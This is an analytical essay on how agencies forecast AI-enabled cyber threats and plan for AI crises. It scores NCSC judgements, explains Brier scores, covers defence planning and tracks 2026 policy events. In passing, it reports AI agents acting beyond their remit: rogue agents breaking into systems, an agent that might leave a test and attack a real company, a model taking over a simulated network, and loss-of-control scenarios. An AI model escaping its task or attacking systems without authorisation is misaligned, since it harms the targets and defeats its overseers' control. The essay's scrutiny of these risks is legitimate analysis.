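The phrase "from low base" also leaves open how to measure a gain. Suppose AI raises a novice's success rate with scam emails from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, and a state's from 20 in 1,000 to 30 in 1,000. The novice becomes five times as effective and the state one and a half times, but per thousand emails the novice gains four extra victims and the state ten. Either could be the greater uplift, and the NCSC doesn't specify which measure it used. A hospital manager deciding which emails to worry about would care about the number of victims.

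### From "no breakthrough" to "technical surprise"

The January 2024 judgements depend on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" in the period. The NCSC defines the term as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It adds that a breakthrough could have large consequences for malware and for attacks on unknown flaws, and that readers should keep the assumption under review.

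An assumption like this protects the forecast. If somebody had announced artificial general intelligence in 2025 and attacks had then changed completely, the NCSC could fairly have said its judgements no longer applied. That is reasonable as long as people can agree on whether the breakthrough happened. "Transformative impact on society" is vague enough to argue over, though few people would say AI had met that description by January 2026.

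In May 2025 the NCSC left out this assumption and wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of about 55 to 75 per cent. The new wording describes the subject more honestly, but the NCSC did not say what would count as a surprise. It is also unclear how to combine this statement with the other judgements. The NCSC may have allowed for surprises when it called fully automated attacks unlikely, or it may have meant that they are unlikely only if no surprise comes.

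Suppose the chance of a surprise is 65 per cent. If the NCSC's "unlikely" (say 30 per cent) already includes surprises, and the chance of fully automated attacks without one is 10 per cent, then the chance of such attacks after a surprise must be about 41 per cent, because 0.65 × 0.41 + 0.35 × 0.10 is roughly 0.30. If the 30 per cent covers only a world without surprises, the overall chance is higher, and could be well over half. A minister could therefore draw quite different conclusions from "unlikely", depending on whether it includes surprises.

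The scope also changed, as the 2025 edition includes attacks on AI systems themselves, which the NCSC excluded in 2024. The 2025 edition leaves out influence operations and has no table of attackers, so readers can't compare the two editions cell by cell.

The third edition, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers current trends and projections to 2028. The agency published it on 3 November 2026 alongside its Annual Review, and most of the press coverage quoted the review.

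### Judgements that somebody could check

Much of each assessment describes what attackers already do, and much of the rest has no end date. The following judgements are the closest to forecasts.

| Edition | Judgement | Likelihood | What a scorer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | A count of attacks, and an estimate of the count without AI |
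| 2024 | Only attackers with good training data, expertise and resources use AI in more sophisticated ways | Highly likely | Details of who carried out such attacks, and how |
| 2025 | AI adds to the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, and doesn't create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | Agreement on what is new |
| 2025 | The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation, already down to days, shrinks further | Almost certain | Dates for a large sample of flaws |
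| 2025 | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Very little, because "everyone" is so demanding |
| 2025 | Somebody develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Definitions of almost every word |

The NCSC judged that AI would increase the volume of attacks, with the highest level of certainty on its scale, but this is hard to confirm. Its own counts vary widely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances*, the NCSC had dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents at the time of its previous review, and Richard Horne later described the number as "fairly steady". The review of November 2026 counted 80. Real attacks may have fallen, or the agency may have counted differently. Even consistent counts would show only the total number of attacks, not how many were added by AI.

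The judgement about new kinds of attack has held up so far. Insurance Times reported that the NCSC's October 2025 review described AI as largely improving existing techniques. A year later the agency found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). The NCSC is assessing its own forecast here and has an obvious reason to be lenient. But few outsiders see as many incidents, and a critic could disprove the judgement without secret evidence by pointing to one well-documented new kind of attack.

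Accounts of the 2026 judgement conflict. In techUK's version, AI's main effect will be to speed up existing techniques, "not to open new attack vectors" (ways into a system). In the Associated Press story *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, carried by Boston 25 News, AI will scale up existing tactics "rather than find brand new vulnerabilities". These claims differ because finding unknown software flaws is itself an existing technique, and in May 2025 the NCSC expected AI's most significant effect to come from it. The AP story also reports that, a week before the review, governments and companies had been rushing to fix two critical flaws that people had found with AI's help in a programming language behind 70 per cent of the world's websites. Those flaws support the 2025 view, which the NCSC still held if techUK's wording is right but had changed if the AP's is.

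The 2024 judgement about who could use AI in sophisticated ways looks weaker. The NCSC thought such attackers would need good training data and expertise in both AI and hacking. The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 had resources and hacking skills, but it used a commercial model already trained by an American company, so it could rely on that company's expertise in AI. The NCSC had partly foreseen this, as it also saw a realistic possibility that such barriers would matter less as better models spread.

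In 2025 the NCSC adjusted its view, writing that only the most capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential and that most other groups would almost certainly use or adapt models built by others. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, the November 2026 review gives the example of Russian hackers, who have been adapting and retraining open-source models instead of building their own from scratch. This confirms the forecast if Russia is one of the "other" groups, but if the NCSC counts it among the most capable states, a leading attacker has chosen the approach that the NCSC expected of everybody else.

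The judgement that the gap between disclosure and attack is shrinking would be the best one to score, because investigators can often date both events. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that this gap was already closing, and in May 2025 that it had "shrunk to days". If the agency had published the median gap in days and a forecast of it for 2027, anybody could check the forecast.

### "Not years, it is months"

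On 22 June 2026, thirteen months after the second assessment, six chiefs from the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They wrote that they expected leading AI models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The signatories included Horne for Britain and two Americans, from CISA and the NSA.

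The three-page statement cites no incident, test result, number or source for this claim, and gives no likelihood or level of confidence for it. The agencies don't say which expectations the models will exceed or what a transformed capability would look like, so anyone checking the claim in 2027 would first have to decide what would make it true.

Near the end, they use a similar phrase to make a different point, warning that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". This claim is about how long a risk assessment stays useful, and it is much easier to defend. AISI's test results alone changed enough between April and December 2026 to put most older assessments out of date.

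Evidence for the larger claim did exist by June. AISI had published results for models that completed its simulated attacks on company networks. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, describes AI agents as making rapid progress on realistic attack scenarios. The agencies may have relied on this, on secret reporting or on what AI companies had told them. Readers couldn't tell, so they had to accept the claim on the signatories' authority.

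Later events partly support the agencies' view. In December, GPT-6 Astra solved a test range that AISI had expected no 2026 model to solve. AI therefore exceeded expectations within six months, although these were a government institute's expectations rather than the industry's.

The NCSC had given a calmer timeline earlier the same month. In a speech at RUSI, a London defence research institute, Horne said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Both statements can be true, because the start of 2028 was about 18 months away, which still fits a timeline of "months". They also describe different things, since one is about what AI can do and the other is about what attackers will do with it. But a company director who heard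 only one statement would form a very different idea of how much time she had, depending on which one it was.

The joint statement's purpose partly explains this. The agencies were urging business leaders to install updates faster, replace old systems and rehearse for a breach, and they admitted that none of this advice was new. A director who followed it would benefit even if the timeline was wrong by several years. This made the forecast less risky to publish without adding any evidence for it.

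### Have fully automated attacks arrived?

In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027." This forecast appears in the body of the assessment, and none of the six key judgements covers it, so a minister who read only the first page would have missed it. In the next sentence the NCSC stated without qualification that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". That claim is stronger than the forecast, because "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance, and an event with those odds might well happen.

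Three kinds of event since then come close:

| Event | What people did | Why it might not count |
|---|---|---|
| The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 | Chose the targets and approved the main steps | Not fully automated |
| Break-ins by rogue AI agents in 2026 | Built and ran the agents, but did not order the break-ins | No hostile attacker, and perhaps no advanced methods |
| GPT-6 Astra's takeover of AISI's Zero Energy network in December 2026 | Set the goal and the starting position | A simulation, with no defenders, that began inside the network |

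"Fully automated" could mean that no person acts after the launch, or that no person is involved even in picking the target. Nobody has described a state or gang carrying out the second kind of attack, and it is hard to see why either would want to. "End-to-end" presumably covers everything from reconnaissance to exfiltration, as in the five rows of the 2024 table. Zero Energy's models skipped the step of getting in.

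"Advanced" is the vaguest of the three words. The NCSC might have meant an attack that uses unknown flaws, beats a well-defended target, or stays hidden for months. An agent that breaks into a poorly protected website through a known flaw does none of these things, however little help it has.

Scorers could disagree most about accidents. Suppose a developer sets an agent a hacking task in a test, and the agent leaves the test and breaks into a real company. The company's engineers would see a fully automated attack. But the NCSC was writing about "threat actors", people and organisations that mean harm, and the developer's staff meant none. An agency that wants to know whether criminals have gained a new capability will leave the accident out, but one that wants to know what attacks hospitals may face next year ought to include it.

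The word "development" supports the opposite reading. A laboratory that builds a system able to carry out an attack of this kind has developed the capability, even if nobody ever uses it on a real target. The NCSC did not write that such an attack was unlikely to take place. On this reading, the Zero Energy result is substantial evidence, and repeating it from outside the network would probably settle the question.

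The most natural reading of the description is that hostile people use AI to carry out a sophisticated attack from start to finish without further help. No public case had met it by December 2026, though the agencies may know of one. The attackers Anthropic reported came close, needing only a handful of human decisions per campaign, and the models have improved a great deal since.

The forecast's end date is unclear. "To 2027" could mean until the start or the end of that year, and the NCSC uses "by 2027" in the same document as if the phrases were equivalent. In its first assessment, the NCSC describes the same period both as "to 2025" and as the two years from January 2024, which ran until January 2026, so "to 2025" must have included all of 2025. By that logic, the later forecast runs until 31 December 2027. Scoring it on 1 January 2027 would probably be too early, although the NCSC's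 wording could be quoted in support.

People who run forecasting tournaments avoid most of these disputes by agreeing, before anyone answers a question, on a closing date, a definition of each term and the source that will decide the outcome. For this forecast, the rules might require a report, from the NCSC or a named security company, of an intrusion in which a hostile group chose the target but gave no further instructions, and the AI found its own way in and copied out data.

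### Working out a Brier score

Once somebody has decided whether an event happened, scoring the forecast is simple. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a method in 1950 for checking weather forecasts that gave probabilities. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Somebody who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

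With "unlikely" read as 30 per cent, the NCSC's forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if fully automated attacks arrive in time and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if they don't. Choosing another number from the 25 to 35 per cent band makes a modest difference:

| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% ("remote chance") | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
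| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the gap punishes confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is q. Then a forecaster who says p can expect an average score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on what she says. The first is zero only when p equals q, so her best strategy is to state the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance is 30 per cent and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. If she says 5 per cent to sound decisive, she expects 0.27, which is worse than she would get by answering 50 per cent every time.

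An agency's average score depends on which forecasts it covers. One example combines the forecast of fully automated attacks with four other judgements from the NCSC's assessments, using the middle of each band: that AI increases the volume and impact of attacks (97.5 per cent), that it works through existing techniques (85), that skilled attackers use it to automate and expand their work (85) and that everyone has AI for defence by 2027 (2.5). If those four turn out as the NCSC expected, their scores add up to only 0.046. The average for all five is then 0.03 if fully automated attacks don't arrive, and 0.11 if they do.

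Both averages look much better than 0.25, mostly because the other judgements were easy. For example, few people in 2025 expected every small business in Britain to have AI defences within two years. The difference between 0.03 and 0.11 comes entirely from the one forecast whose meaning is disputed.

### What one result can show

If fully automated attacks arrive before the end of 2027, the NCSC won't necessarily have made a mistake, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen three times in ten. A rival analyst who had given 60 per cent would score 0.16, better than the NCSC's 0.49. But the result should shift a fair observer's odds towards her by only a factor of two, because she thought the event twice as likely as the NCSC did. An observer who had thought the NCSC four times as likely as her to be the better judge should still think it twice as likely.

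The proper test of an agency's use of the word "unlikely" is how often the events it calls unlikely happen. If an agency made twenty such judgements and each event had a 30 per cent chance, about six would happen, and the total would fall between three and nine about nine times in ten. For a much worse agency, whose "unlikely" events happen half the time, the total would still fall in that range in about 41 per cent of cases. Even twenty judgements would therefore often be too few to expose an agency that was using the word badly.

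That arithmetic works only if the judgements are independent, but most of the NCSC's depend on how fast AI improves. If progress is faster than the NCSC assumed, the agency could be wrong about automation, the speed of attacks and the spread of tools all at once, and ten errors would then be little more informative than one.

### Studies of scored intelligence forecasts

Scoring an agency's forecasting properly takes hundreds of forecasts with numerical probabilities, and very few agencies have allowed it. In the fullest published study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian strategic intelligence unit whose analysts had assigned a probability to each one. Barnes had managed analysts there, so he was partly assessing his own unit's work. The forecasts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't, and senior analysts did better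 than junior ones.

The analysts' main fault was caution. Events they rated as likely happened more often than their numbers implied, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes showed that shifting the numbers towards 0 or 100 per cent afterwards could correct much of this.

It would be rash to apply that correction to the NCSC and treat its "unlikely" as 20 per cent. The Canadian unit worked on foreign politics, where analysts have long histories to consult and "no change" is often right. In AI, people who expected no change have lately been wrong, as AISI found with Zero Energy. If analysts are underestimating AI's progress, correcting for too much caution would make their forecasts less accurate.

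When analysts express likelihood only in words, researchers have to guess the probabilities. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2012) proposed asking several readers to infer a probability from each passage, then scoring those figures for accuracy. Bradley Stastny and Lehner (2018) used this method to compare American intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded on the outcome of events. The market was more accurate on the 99 questions compared. Mandel replied in 2019 that it was too soon to draw that conclusion, partly because the comparison relied on readers' guesses about what the reports meant. The analysts who wrote the reports might have given different figures. The same objection would apply if an outsider read the NCSC's sentence as 30 per cent.

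The US intelligence agencies' research arm also ran a public forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Its most successful team, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. A 2013 newspaper column spread the claim that the best of them had beaten professional analysts with access to classified information by about 30 per cent. However, a later analysis traced part of that gap to how each side combined its individual forecasts rather than to the forecasters themselves.

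These results give some reason to trust intelligence forecasts over months, but less over years. Most tournament questions closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. The NCSC's forecasts on AI cover roughly two years, and nobody has published scores for a large set of intelligence forecasts about a technology that changes this quickly. The agency could start building such a set with little effort by having its analysts record a probability beside each likelihood word, privately if it prefers, and a date for checking the forecast.

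## From chart to decision in defence planning

Defence planners have to spend money long before anyone can check whether their forecasts were right. Generous, Cook and Pruet note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020, that builders expect to finish it in 2031, and that the class will serve until late in the century. The people who set its requirements had to imagine enemies several decades away.

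### Threat reports attached to weapons

A major American weapons programme gets its own threat assessment, called a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. According to the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), a steering group of programme staff, testers and intelligence analysts first identifies what the weapon must do, which of its parts are critical and what could defeat it. An intelligence centre then writes the report from standard modules on foreign threats, explaining why each one matters to this weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency checks the reports for certain large programmes. If no formal report is available, analysts can write an unvalidated one, which the department says is often "preferable to no threat Intel at all".

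The group also sets "critical intelligence parameters", which are thresholds for an enemy's abilities. If a ship's guns can stop 50 drones attacking together, the threshold might be an enemy who can coordinate more than 50. The Department of Defense instruction *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) requires a programme manager to call a review board if an enemy passes a threshold, though the aim is to foresee this and pay for an upgrade first. It also tells managers to plan against the threat expected at least ten years after a system enters service, so a ship due in 2030 would be planned against the threat of 2040 or later.

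AI makes ten-year projections especially difficult. Generous and his co-authors, two of whom work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, give the example of predicting protein shapes. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. An analyst who extended that trend would not have expected the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved in 2020 until the 2070s. Generous and his co-authors chose fields in which AI did very well, so their examples show that such leaps happen but not how often. In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they added that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret.

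A threshold requires no date, so it suits AI better than a ten-year forecast. But a rival might cross it overnight by updating its drones' software, while the navy would need years to fit new guns.

### Approved scenarios and war games

The Pentagon uses Defense Planning Scenarios to decide how many ships, aircraft and soldiers it needs. GAO, the US government's auditor, defines a scenario as a "high-level description of a plausible threat", with a strategy for dealing with it and the assumptions planners should use, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Military Doesn't Know How Many Troops*.

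Michael Fitzsimmons, an analyst who took part in the Pentagon's common scenario process, described it in a 2019 study for the U.S. Army War College. Before 2002, each service generally justified its requests with its own scenarios and threat assessments, so it could choose scenarios that favoured those requests. The Pentagon then introduced the common process. In an invented example, policy officials might write a scenario in which a rival blockades an island in 2035 and uses AI to direct its drones. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's senior officers, sets out which American forces would fight and how. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies data on the rival's weapons and likely moves. Budget analysts combine all this into a data set for war games and computer simulations. The navy can then rerun the scenario with ten more submarines to see whether the blockade fails sooner.

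Nobody has observed the rival's AI of 2035, so the result depends heavily on what the intelligence analysts assumed about it. If they assumed the rival's drones can't find submarines, ten more submarines will probably look like a good purchase.

Fitzsimmons found that the process helped officials develop particular weapons but had much less influence on strategy. Its detailed data and formal approvals did not match the way senior officials argue and bargain. He found no mention of the process in the memoirs of defence secretaries Donald Rumsfeld, Robert Gates and Leon Panetta.

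GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) also found that the scenarios were so complex that the Defense Department had not kept them up to date, and that the services rarely tested important assumptions. Service officials feared that bolder studies might "jeopardize their forces or limit their options", according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*.

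The Pentagon set up a working group in 2021 to oversee this analysis and issued new standards in 2022. Analysts must now include at least one case based on the common scenario, add cases that differ from it, and test how results change if a new technology works better or worse than expected. GAO closed its recommendations as implemented but noted that keeping the scenarios current would take sustained attention. The scenarios are classified, so outsiders can't check whether the services follow the standards or whether any scenario includes an AI system acting without a human enemy.

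### From named enemies to capabilities

In the 1990s the Pentagon mostly planned for two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea. By 2001 a senior official thought this approach less useful than it had been ten years earlier, because it was unclear who the country's future enemies would be but their abilities could be forecast, according to DVIDS's *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*. That year the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* made it official policy to plan for how an adversary might fight, rather than who it would be or where.

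A planner who starts from a named threat might prepare for Chinese drones near Taiwan. One who starts from capabilities might prepare for any attack by several hundred cheap drones, including one by a terrorist group that had bought them. The second approach suits AI in one way, because a state, a gang or a lone attacker can use the same downloaded model.

Critics thought capability-based planning was too vague. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) argued that it offered "false clarity" and narrowed strategic thinking instead of broadening it. A planner who never names the enemy doesn't have to work out distances, bases or numbers, and may buy drone defences with too short a range for the Pacific. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?*, the Pentagon under Gates, who succeeded Rumsfeld, returned to planning mostly against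 specific, current dangers.

In August 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to abolish the formal system for approving capabilities across the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Under a November version of the order, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the services set their own requirements. A council of senior officers ranks the military's "Key Operational Problems" every year, and a new board recommends money for those near the top. The ranking forces officials to set priorities. But the problems are supposed to come from the National Defense Strategy and similar guidance, so a danger that the guidance omits may never reach the list.

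### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a six-page memorandum, on 9 January. He treats the threat as losing a race. He writes that the military must become an "AI-first" force and build on its lead over "our adversaries", whom he doesn't name. He cites no intelligence assessment and doesn't estimate how large the lead is or how likely the country is to lose it. He mentions a presidential order on AI dominance, the rapid improvement of commercial models, and American advantages such as computing power and two decades of combat data. These are mostly reasons to expect success and reveal little about any rival.

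The evidence may exist elsewhere. A directive to staff doesn't normally argue its case as an intelligence assessment would. The memorandum also has a classified annex, though Hegseth describes the annex only as a list of special initiatives. ODNI's public assessment, which names China as the most capable competitor in AI, came out two months after the memorandum.

The idea of a race shapes what the department does. Hegseth orders seven projects, including one on fighting with and against AI-enabled weapons and another on AI agents that help plan battles. He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. A new board can waive rules that the law doesn't require, and he lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers".

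Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. He gives no probability or size for either harm. His claim is plausible for software that drafts routine letters, because mistakes do little harm and staff learn by using it. It is much less obvious for an agent that helps choose targets, and Hegseth doesn't separate the two. In his favour, a military that tests for years may end up with obsolete tools. But 30 days leaves little time to find a dangerous fault, and the break-ins by rogue AI agents came later that year.

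The strategy requires measures of the department's speed, its use of AI and the effect on its missions, but no measure of any rival's progress. The department could therefore meet every target without learning whether it was still ahead of its rivals.

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research organisation, told The Cipher Brief that "there isn't one AI threat, there's a whole portfolio". She listed adversaries who use AI for cyber attacks and influence operations, those who steal or copy American models, and those racing to use it militarily. Hegseth's memorandum mainly concerns the last group. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not match the strategy's ambitions, although Hegseth pointed to money that Congress had already provided.

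### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Hegseth's comparison would be easier to judge with numbers. Planners often can't agree on any, but they can still work out how much the disagreement matters.

Suppose a navy fears that an AI agent will shut down the computer system that loads its supply ships. For £2 million it can print paper loading plans and train crews to use them, which would cut the loss from such an attack by £600 million, from £1,000 million to £400 million. If p is the probability of the attack, the preparation is worth its cost when 600p is greater than 2, or when p is above about 0.33 per cent. The navy's experts give estimates from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

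| Probability of attack | Expected saving (£ million) | Saving minus cost (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.33% | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 6 | +4 |
| 10% | 60 | +58 |

The experts' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point of 0.33 per cent, so they can't settle the choice by themselves. But a disagreement between experts changes the advice only if their estimates are on opposite sides of that point. Experts who say 1 and 10 per cent should give the same advice, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten, while those who say 0.1 and 0.5 per cent differ by only a factor of five and should give opposite advice. The navy can therefore stop arguing about 1 versus 10 per cent and ask the most sceptical expert why her estimate is below 0.33 per cent.

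She may be answering a different question. If she means 0.1 per cent a year and the paper plans last for ten years, the chance over their lifetime is about 1 per cent, and preparing is worth the cost. The other figures need checking too. If the plans would cut the loss only to £900 million, the break-even probability rises to 2 per cent, so a cheap trial of the plans could be worth more than another survey of experts.

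Officials who use a risk matrix, or any ranking by probability times harm, would deal with the highest expected harm first. Suppose the navy also loses £20 million a year to invoice fraud. Even at a 1 per cent yearly chance, the attack has an expected harm of only £10 million, so fraud ranks higher. But if the best fraud filter costs £15 million and prevents £10 million of losses, the navy should skip the filter and buy the paper plans. The ranking leaves out what each remedy costs and how much harm it prevents, and a smaller threat may have a much cheaper remedy.

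Another rule avoids probabilities altogether. The planner works out her regret for each choice, meaning how much more it cost than the best choice would have, given what happened. She then picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. With only two options, the paper plans have a largest regret of £2 million, if no attack comes, and doing nothing has one of £598 million. The choice is easy until a contractor offers a second computer system for £40 million, which would cut the loss to £300 million:

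| Choice | Cost if no attack (£ million) | Cost if attack (£ million) | Largest regret (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 660 |
| Paper plans | 2 | 402 | 62 |
| Second computer system | 40 | 340 | 40 |

The rule now favours the second system. It costs £38 million more than the paper plans and would save £100 million more in an attack, so it is worth buying only if the probability of an attack exceeds 38 per cent, almost four times the highest expert estimate. Because the rule ignores likelihood, it can justify large spending on very improbable events, so it is safer to use it for spotting a disastrous mistake than for setting a budget.

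Planners can also look for measures that help in every scenario. The paper plans would be useful in a power cut too. If a power cut has a 5 per cent chance over the same period and the plans would save £30 million in one, that adds £1.5 million to their expected value. The expected savings from an AI attack then need to cover only the remaining £0.5 million of the cost, so the break-even probability falls to about 0.08 per cent. Even the expert who puts the chance of an attack at 0.1 per cent should now agree to prepare.

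Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach to advanced AI in general. They want officials to ask how to prepare for a range of futures, and they value flexibility, adaptiveness and robustness to shocks. They also say forecasters should estimate how a policy would change an outcome. In the navy's case, a forecast of a 1 per cent chance of attack would be little use to the planner without an estimate of how much the paper plans would save.

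Finally, the navy can set a threshold now and act when something crosses it. For example, it might buy the second system once an AI agent breaks into a defended network from outside in a published test. Sarma and colleagues suggest broader triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects by themselves or automating more than half of AI research.

A threshold is useful only if the warning comes early enough. If the second system takes 18 months to build, the navy needs a sign that appears at least 18 months before the danger. Results from AISI's Zero Energy range suggest that AI can improve faster than that. The navy could choose an earlier sign, such as an agent taking over an undefended network, but would risk buying a system it doesn't need.

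People may also disagree about where a threshold lies or whether anything has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies publish quite different danger thresholds, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm a crossing. The Pentagon's parameters for weapons reduce this problem because officials write the threshold down in advance, assign analysts to watch it and know which board will meet if it is crossed.

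### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a trial of capability-based planning for AI crises. It uses the scenario set described earlier, with four classes of danger and eight scenarios for each. That would make 32 scenarios, though the paper's stated total is 28 in one place and 29 in another.

They define a capability as an action that a government can apply to a target, such as cutting off an AI model that is already in use. They listed 65. For each pair of capability and scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

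- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scores effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. Effectiveness runs from no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Side effects run from money and effort alone to harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk. If the scenario creates no need for the capability, the rater leaves the rest blank.

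A government can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The last column shows an invented case in which officials cut off a rogue model that hospitals also use. The rater gives the cutoff 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects, and sees no substitute for it. The scenario threatens a global catastrophe but not human extinction.

| Rule | When a capability counts | Cutting off the model |
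|---|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects | Counts |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | Counts |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly, at a cost in money and effort only | Doesn't count |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it | Counts |
| Worst case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence | Doesn't count |

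A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts. Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, had the highest scores under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could act before deciding how much risk it would accept.

The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in 4 per cent of scenarios and cutting off deployed AI systems came top with 32 per cent. Someone has to coordinate the response in almost every crisis, but coordination alone is rarely enough to end one.

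The agreement among the other four rules means less than it seems to, because they all allow a capability that helps only partly and so share much of the same test. The one rule that requires more produced a different order. A government that cares most about stopping a crisis would therefore still have to choose between the rules.

The trial also covered preparation. A government could improvise many responses to biological and cyber crises because existing institutions do similar work, but it could improvise far fewer responses to a loss of control or a concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government would simultaneously need 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, so one with 11 of them might still fail.

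These results come from those 13 capabilities, a fifth of the list. The researchers did the ratings themselves, and no pair got more than two. They call the specific ranking tentative. Rating the full list against even 28 scenarios would mean 1,820 pairs and up to 9,100 judgements from each rater. Many would be guesses, since no government has tried to contain a runaway AI model.

Mengesha and colleagues leave the scenarios unweighted to avoid predicting which is most likely. They acknowledge that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting, as it did in the US National Planning Scenarios. They also rate what a hypothetical competent government would need rather than what any real government has, and they don't say when to invest.

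### Can a planner prepare for everything?

An old objection to capability-based planning is that preparing for everything sets no priorities. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their scenarios call for far more capabilities than any government could afford. Their ratings rank the capabilities roughly but don't amount to a budget. Counting how many scenarios call for a capability also tends to favour broadly described ones. "Mobilise institutions" fits almost any crisis, partly because the phrase is so vague, while the legal power to shut down one company's data centres fits few crises but may be what matters in them.

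Supporters can reply that the method was never meant to remove hard choices. Paul Davis of RAND, one of its main theorists, wrote in 2002 that planners should seek capabilities suited to many circumstances while working within a budget that forces them to choose. Planners who ignore the budget limit are open to the objection, but so are those who list many named threats and fund a response to every one.

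Planners can begin with measures cheap enough to need little justification. Mengesha and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which institution would lead in each type of AI crisis, and checking whether officials already have working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators. They cite research by Chatham House, a London policy institute, which found that governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19 rather than beforehand. For costly measures, such as a system for shutting down data centres, planners can ask how probable the threat would have to be to justify the cost, and whether any serious expert's estimate is that high.

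Britain's Cabinet Office led the 2026 review of national response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments.

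## How threat projections have moved AI policy, towards alarm and towards delay

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Officials feared what people might do with the models. Anthropic said it had received no reports of misuse that had led to harm.

### Eighteen days of restrictions

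Both products run on the same underlying model. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed and went to fewer customers. The order also covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. The National Law Review calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

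| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the order at 5.21pm Washington time and disables both |
| 26 June | Selected US partners regain Mythos 5; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to partners the government has vetted |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

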